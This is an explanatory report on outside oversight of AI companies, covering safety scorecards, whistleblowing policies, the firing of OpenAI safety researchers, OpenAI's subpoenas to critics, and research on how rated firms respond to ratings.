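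OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published details.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people who handle secrets may also use them as an ordinary precaution. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and even Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. But a model's design can also be a safety issue. The researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An employee with that concern may be unable to explain it to an evaluator without revealing something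 confidential.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious, whatever OpenAI's motive was. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, they can't know what they may safely tell METR or Apollo Research. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing secrets by giving staff clear written rules on what they may discuss with its outside assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

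### Whistleblowing policies

A good whistleblowing policy should protect employees before a dispute becomes bitter. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details in the institute's survey or published related policies, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

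Other companies probably have unpublished reporting procedures, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to give some safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. But published rules help an employee deciding whether to speak up, perhaps with a lawyer's or journalist's help, because outsiders can read them and hold the company to them.

Reviewers liked that the existing policies let staff report in more than one way, including anonymously, and that some covered AI-specific matters such as breaking the company's safety framework or misleading a regulator. The policies were much weaker on what happens after a report. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigations and on checks that the system works, so employees have little assurance that anyone competent and independent will look into their reports.

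The reviewers found that conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba was worse than the companies' written policies. The contrast was sharpest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers cited complaints of retaliation and staff dissent over military contracts. Some of these cases are unrelated to catastrophic risk, but they matter here because employees who see a company punish one kind of complaint will reasonably expect it to punish others.

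The reviewers gave their grades before the October dismissals, which would probably have counted against OpenAI. It would have been hard to decide by how much, because a company can issue the same statement whether it fired someone for a real leak or used a leak as a pretext.

California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't protect reports to a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, so a safety researcher who wants to tell METR something depends mostly on the company's goodwill.

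### Do watchdogs help the people inside?

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that outside critics and objecting employees make each other stronger. He reasons that companies fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A critic who explains clearly what a company did wrong gives its employees something to raise at the next meeting, and employees who object give the critic a reason to keep asking.

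The three researchers fired by OpenAI seem to have found outside watchdogs useful, since they used their last public appeal, an open letter, to urge the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. But their case also shows how the relationship between employees and watchdogs can go wrong, because they apparently came under suspicion for their contact with outsiders.

Outsiders may merely repeat what internal teams already do, with worse access and while taking up staff time. Some repetition is useful, however, because the first checker works for the company. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey found a misreported answer that nobody at Anthropic had corrected before publication. Outsiders can also look for what a team has missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an arrangement in which the evaluator Transluce examines OpenAI's own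 alignment tests for gaps, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, helping them analyse and debug models during training. Goodfire is therefore closer to an extension of the internal team, so its work should count for less as an independent check.

Scorecards could also push teams towards work that scores well. The Index counts published safety papers and SaferAI rewards detailed promises, so a manager who wanted a better grade could move people from testing to writing. None of the Index's 37 indicators is specifically about withholding a model that fails its tests, so the most consequential thing OpenAI's safety team is known to have done in 2026 might earn it little credit.

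There isn't much evidence that this has happened. A grade depends on many things a safety team doesn't control, such as lobbying and military contracts, and at OpenAI the stronger pressure seems to be to ship products. In a company like that, some pressure to publish could be healthy. The danger would grow if a law or a large customer required a particular score.

The first of these three views has the most support, provided employees can talk to outsiders without risking their jobs. A watchdog that only reads documents can't offer them much protection and has no power over a release.

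Governments can order a company to suspend an AI model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The department used export-control rules, which Congress didn't write for testing AI models. The government institutes that test models can generally only advise.

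The table compares each group's usual position. Individual contracts differ, and required safety audits of frontier AI companies are still mostly a proposal.

| | What it sees | Who pays | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Unreleased models, raw results, internal debates | The company | What the company approves | It can recommend a delay, but executives decide |
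| Scorecard author | Public documents and answers to questionnaires | Donors, or nobody | Anything | No |
| External evaluator | The versions of a model the company supplies | Often the company; donors in METR's case | Often only what the company has reviewed | No, unless the company has agreed to wait |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | Donors in METR's case; no general rule yet | Its findings, sometimes with redactions or prior approval | No, but it can warn people early |
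| Auditor | Whatever it needs to check a claim, if the company or the law allows | Usually the company, under most proposals | A conclusion, without confidential details | Only if a law or contract requires a pass |
| Government institute | Some unreleased models, plus government expertise on weapons and intelligence | Taxpayers | Part of its findings; officials get the rest | Generally not, though other parts of government may |

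## Whether public grades change what companies do

Outside graders can't stop a release, so a grade changes what a company does only if people with power over the company act on it or the company itself chooses to. Journalists might embarrass the executives, and employees, customers, investors or lawmakers might press for changes. A company might also learn of a weakness it had missed and fix it without any pressure.

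### Who might act on a grade

Grades can embarrass companies only if they are publicised, and the AI Safety Index gets plenty of coverage. The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition. But companies have mostly answered bad grades by defending themselves. Google DeepMind and Mistral, for example, both responded by criticising the ratings, without promising any change. After SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind below Meta in July 2025, Google DeepMind said the ratings left out some of its safety work, Semafor reported. Mistral said the Index penalised open models.

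The evidence about staff is thin and comes largely from the Index's own publisher. Max Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half the companies took part in 2026, after almost no interest at first. But a company's public relations staff could complete the survey without anyone testing a model more carefully as a result.

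Customers could have more influence, because a company listens to a bank about to sign a large contract. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the Index to corporate buyers as a way to compare how suppliers are run. It advised them to ask for recent test results, plans for handling incidents and explanations of any weakened safety commitments, but gave no example of a buyer who had done so. A bank's priorities also differ from the Index panel's, since it cares much more about whether a model leaks its data than about whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Investors similarly neglect catastrophic risks, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

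The best example of grades influencing lawmakers comes from California. A 2025 report on frontier AI, written by experts the governor had convened, cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of how little companies disclose, and Senate Bill 53 drew on that report. But Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, had also led the transparency index, so he might have made the same argument without a score to cite. Encode, whose founder sits on the Index panel, influenced the bill even more directly. It helped draft the law, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. People who grade AI companies may well affect the law more by working on bills than by grading.

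G42 is the clearest case of a company using a watchdog's judgment. SaferAI helped it write its safety framework, without needing to embarrass it first. The Index also gives each company advice, such as telling xAI to build a substantial safety team and to connect its danger thresholds to release decisions. A manager at xAI who already wanted a bigger team could quote this advice in a budget meeting. But it gives xAI little new information, because the company already knows how many safety staff it has. Companies learn much more from outsiders with access, like the METR employee who found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

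### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta published a fuller safety framework between December 2025 and July 2026, and its score rose slightly, from 1.10 to 1.32. Its rise from sixth place to fourth is only weak evidence of the Index's success. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, because the two companies that had been just ahead of it both fell below 1.10.

xAI's score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, and the company stopped answering the survey. In December, xAI and Meta had both received a D, with almost the same score. Only Meta improved afterward, so the grade may have shamed Meta into improving, but it did not have that effect on xAI.

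Legal requirements could also explain Meta's new framework. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta and xAI were both among the five, so the deadlines could explain why each wrote more, but not why their grades diverged. Meta also released Muse Spark, its first model under new AI leadership, in April 2026, which gave it a reason to run new tests regardless of the Index.

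Changes to the Index may also explain part of xAI's fall, because the institute had added an indicator on serious incidents. The company's lack of response to the survey probably mattered less.

Nobody can observe what Meta would have done without the Index. The Index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, but SaferAI does, so they aren't a clean comparison group. Comparing practices within one company might work better. If Meta had improved on practices the Index scores, but not on equally easy ones that no scorecard covers, the Index would be a more likely cause. Even then, a few companies would provide very little data.

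A company's own explanation would help show whether a grade changed its behavior, but companies often do what a critic wanted without giving a reason, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-4o's missing system card. They may also credit or ignore a watchdog for reasons unrelated to whether it influenced them.

### When an agency rated polluters

Researchers have much better evidence from industries with hundreds of rated firms. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings by KLD Research & Analytics, an agency whose ratings guided investors who wanted to buy shares only in responsible companies. As with Meta, a firm's rating and its later behaviour may have a common cause. To address this, Chatterji and Toffel used KLD's decision to rate many more firms, which gave those firms ratings for a reason unrelated to any change in the firms themselves.

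The researchers followed several hundred firms and found that those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve.

Ratings can also affect unrated firms. In research published in 2015, Sharkey and Bromley compared how many pounds of toxic chemicals were released each year by firms that KLD started rating between 2001 and 2004 and by firms that stayed unrated, according to Chicago Booth. Being rated affected a firm's emissions whether its rating was good or bad. Some unrated firms also cut their emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Their managers may have expected to be rated later.

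But favourable ratings may do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which a favourable rating led firms to perform worse. If poor ratings lead firms to improve and good ratings lead them to make less effort, ratings could narrow the gap between firms without improving the average much.

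KLD's criticism was also more accurate than its praise. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that firms with more KLD-listed environmental concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. The environmental strengths KLD listed didn't accurately predict pollution or rule-breaking. Something similar may be true of AI scorecards, because a company with no safety framework can't follow one, but a company with an excellent framework may not follow it either.

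### When a magazine ranked law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a much more powerful rating, the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News. Their paper *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) uses interviews with law school staff to explain how the ranking changed the schools it was supposed to measure. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, used more than 200 interviews. Interviews can show how people inside a school reasoned about the ranking, but they can't measure how much change it caused.

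The U.S. News formula for ranking law schools combined reputation, selectivity, jobs for graduates and faculty resources, as Good Authority explains. Schools moved money towards whatever counted, changed what their staff worked on, and looked for tricks. Some admitted applicants with lower test scores to part-time programmes, because the magazine at first counted only full-time students' scores. For years, a graduate working in a beauty salon could count as employed, the same as one at a law firm. In an interview carried by GSRA (2016), Sauder called this "a continual game", as schools kept looking for other ways to raise their rank after U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the rules on reporting jobs.

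Most deans seem to have detested the ranking, and one compared it to a cockroach infestation, but they responded to it because applicants used it to choose a school. Grades might therefore influence Mistral despite its contempt for the Index, but only if a low grade could hurt the company.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

| | Rated polluters | Law schools | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
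| Who uses the ratings | Investors choosing shares | Applicants choosing a school | Mainly specialists, campaigners and journalists |
| How many are rated | Several hundred | Nearly 200 | Nine in the Index, twelve in SaferAI's paper |
| Cheap ways to improve | Available to some firms | Many, including tricks | Publishing policies and answering surveys |
| Results measured separately from the rating | Toxic emissions | Graduates' exam results and jobs | No agreed measure |

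The last row shows the biggest obstacle to repeating this research on AI. Chatterji and Toffel could use pounds of emissions to check whether firms with poor ratings became cleaner. An AI company that goes from a D to a C may have made its models safer or only described them better, and nobody has a comparable measure to show which.

Regulation makes the comparison more encouraging. The firms that responded most to KLD's ratings were in highly regulated industries, and California's Senate Bill 53 has made American AI companies somewhat more regulated. Companies have more reason to worry about a bad grade from a nonprofit if the state's Attorney General might read it.

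Investors and customers put less pressure on AI companies than on the organizations in the other two cases. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, so shareholders who disliked a grade would struggle to act on it. A law school that fell ten places lost applicants, but a customer who wants the most capable AI model has few alternatives. The effect on employees seems more promising than the existing evidence can show, because skilled staff are harder for an AI company to replace.

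These conditions suggest that grades will mostly affect practices that are easy to change and easy to see. A company might publish its whistleblowing policy to improve a grade. It seems much less likely to delay a model for three months while competitors release theirs.

### Writing for the grader

The Future of Life Institute says its advice can help companies raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". That makes sense if the aim is quick improvement, since the polluters with cheap options were among those that responded most. But improvements that take little effort are also the easiest to fake. Several companies could raise their scores by publishing a safety framework, and a consultant could write a good one in a few weeks without the company changing how it tests its models.

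Graders can check whether a company follows its written policies by comparing them with its conduct. The Index panel did this with Meta's whistleblowing policy, but it knew about the company's non-disparagement agreement only because that had become public. If a company ignores its new framework without outsiders finding out, a panel that relies on documents may give it credit for the framework for years.

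Companies can also answer the survey selectively, for example by describing a strong monitoring system in detail but skipping the question about who can override the safety team. The institute publishes the responses, so readers can see the gaps. It could also give no credit for answers without a supporting document. Some answers aren't self-serving, though. Google DeepMind admitted that it had changed a model slightly after its final safety tests, which could only have hurt its grade.

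A company that ranks first can be tempted to present its rank as proof of safety. Absolute standards counter this well, because anyone who looks up Anthropic's first place in the Index will also see its C+. A ranking without grades, like the one for law schools, would have hidden this. Firms praised in KLD's early ratings relaxed, but that risk may be smaller for a company whose best overall grade is a C+. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while it held first place, but companies ranked below it did the same.

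Watchdogs can change their indicators once companies have learned to satisfy them, as U.S. News did with its rules. This makes grades from different years harder to compare, which is already a problem in interpreting the fall in xAI's grade. A watchdog could publish two scores for a year or two, one on the old indicators and one on the new. It could also keep the same indicators but check a few at random in much more depth, asking for the records behind a claim. Companies wouldn't know which claims they would have to prove, so they would have a reason to make all of them true.

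### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also respond by targeting their critics. On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston was the only employee of The Midas Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. OpenAI asked who funded the group and requested its documents on OpenAI's governance and restructuring. OpenAI was then seeking state officials' approval to change its for-profit structure. Johnston said the request would have covered every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about it.

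A sheriff's deputy delivered a similar subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, which is strongly critical of OpenAI, reproduces the list of demands. They included the names of Encode's funders, its communications about OpenAI with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, and all its documents about Senate Bill 53, which was still before the legislature.

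OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were a routine part of defending the company against a lawsuit by Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and The Midas Project had campaigned against the restructuring that Musk opposed. Kwon wanted to find out whether a competitor was funding or coordinating the critics. He added that lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed Senate Bill 53.

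It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk paid for Encode's brief. Encode and Johnston both say Musk has never funded them, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered if OpenAI had asked only that. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill to defend itself against Musk. The subpoena to Johnston didn't mention the bill, but his group wasn't involved in the lawsuit.

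Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. The Decoder quotes him warning against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His objection is better evidence that watchdogs can influence employees than anything about the Index, although he was reacting to the company's treatment of its critics, not to a grade.

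The subpoenas produced little for OpenAI. Encode objected and withheld its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said the evidence-gathering period had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the trial of Musk's lawsuit began on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The Midas Project continued its work, and by February 2026 it was accusing OpenAI of violating Senate Bill 53.

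The subpoenas still strained small organisations. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his career. Futurism reported that Johnston told an interviewer insurers had refused to cover his group. Former employees may also hesitate to talk to a watchdog if the company could later demand their messages. The subpoenas show that OpenAI took these groups seriously as opponents in court and in politics, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it cared about its grades.

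### Who pays the watchdogs

Kwon's question about funding is fair to ask of any watchdog. Most rely on donations, so they don't have to please the companies they grade, but they do depend on a fairly small group of donors who already worry about advanced AI. For example, those donors are more likely to pay for a scorecard on the risk of losing control of AI than for one on how chatbots affect schoolwork. A watchdog that concluded the danger was exaggerated might also find it harder to raise money.

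The Future of Life Institute has unusually secure funding. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. It can afford a survey, a panel and lawyers. Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch with no funding, and a group the size of The Midas Project could struggle to pay for a single lawsuit. Small watchdogs therefore have more reason to make only claims that are easy to defend, such as whether a company published a document by its deadline. METR has larger donors but relies on companies for access.

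The institute also has awkward ties to companies it grades. Musk, whose company xAI got an F, gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, which is presumably why OpenAI's lawyers asked Encode about the institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic comes first in the Index. His investment probably doesn't explain that result, because the panel assigns the grades, and AI Lab Watch and SaferAI also put Anthropic first. But the institute should list such ties on the same page as the grades, since it marks companies down for poor disclosure.
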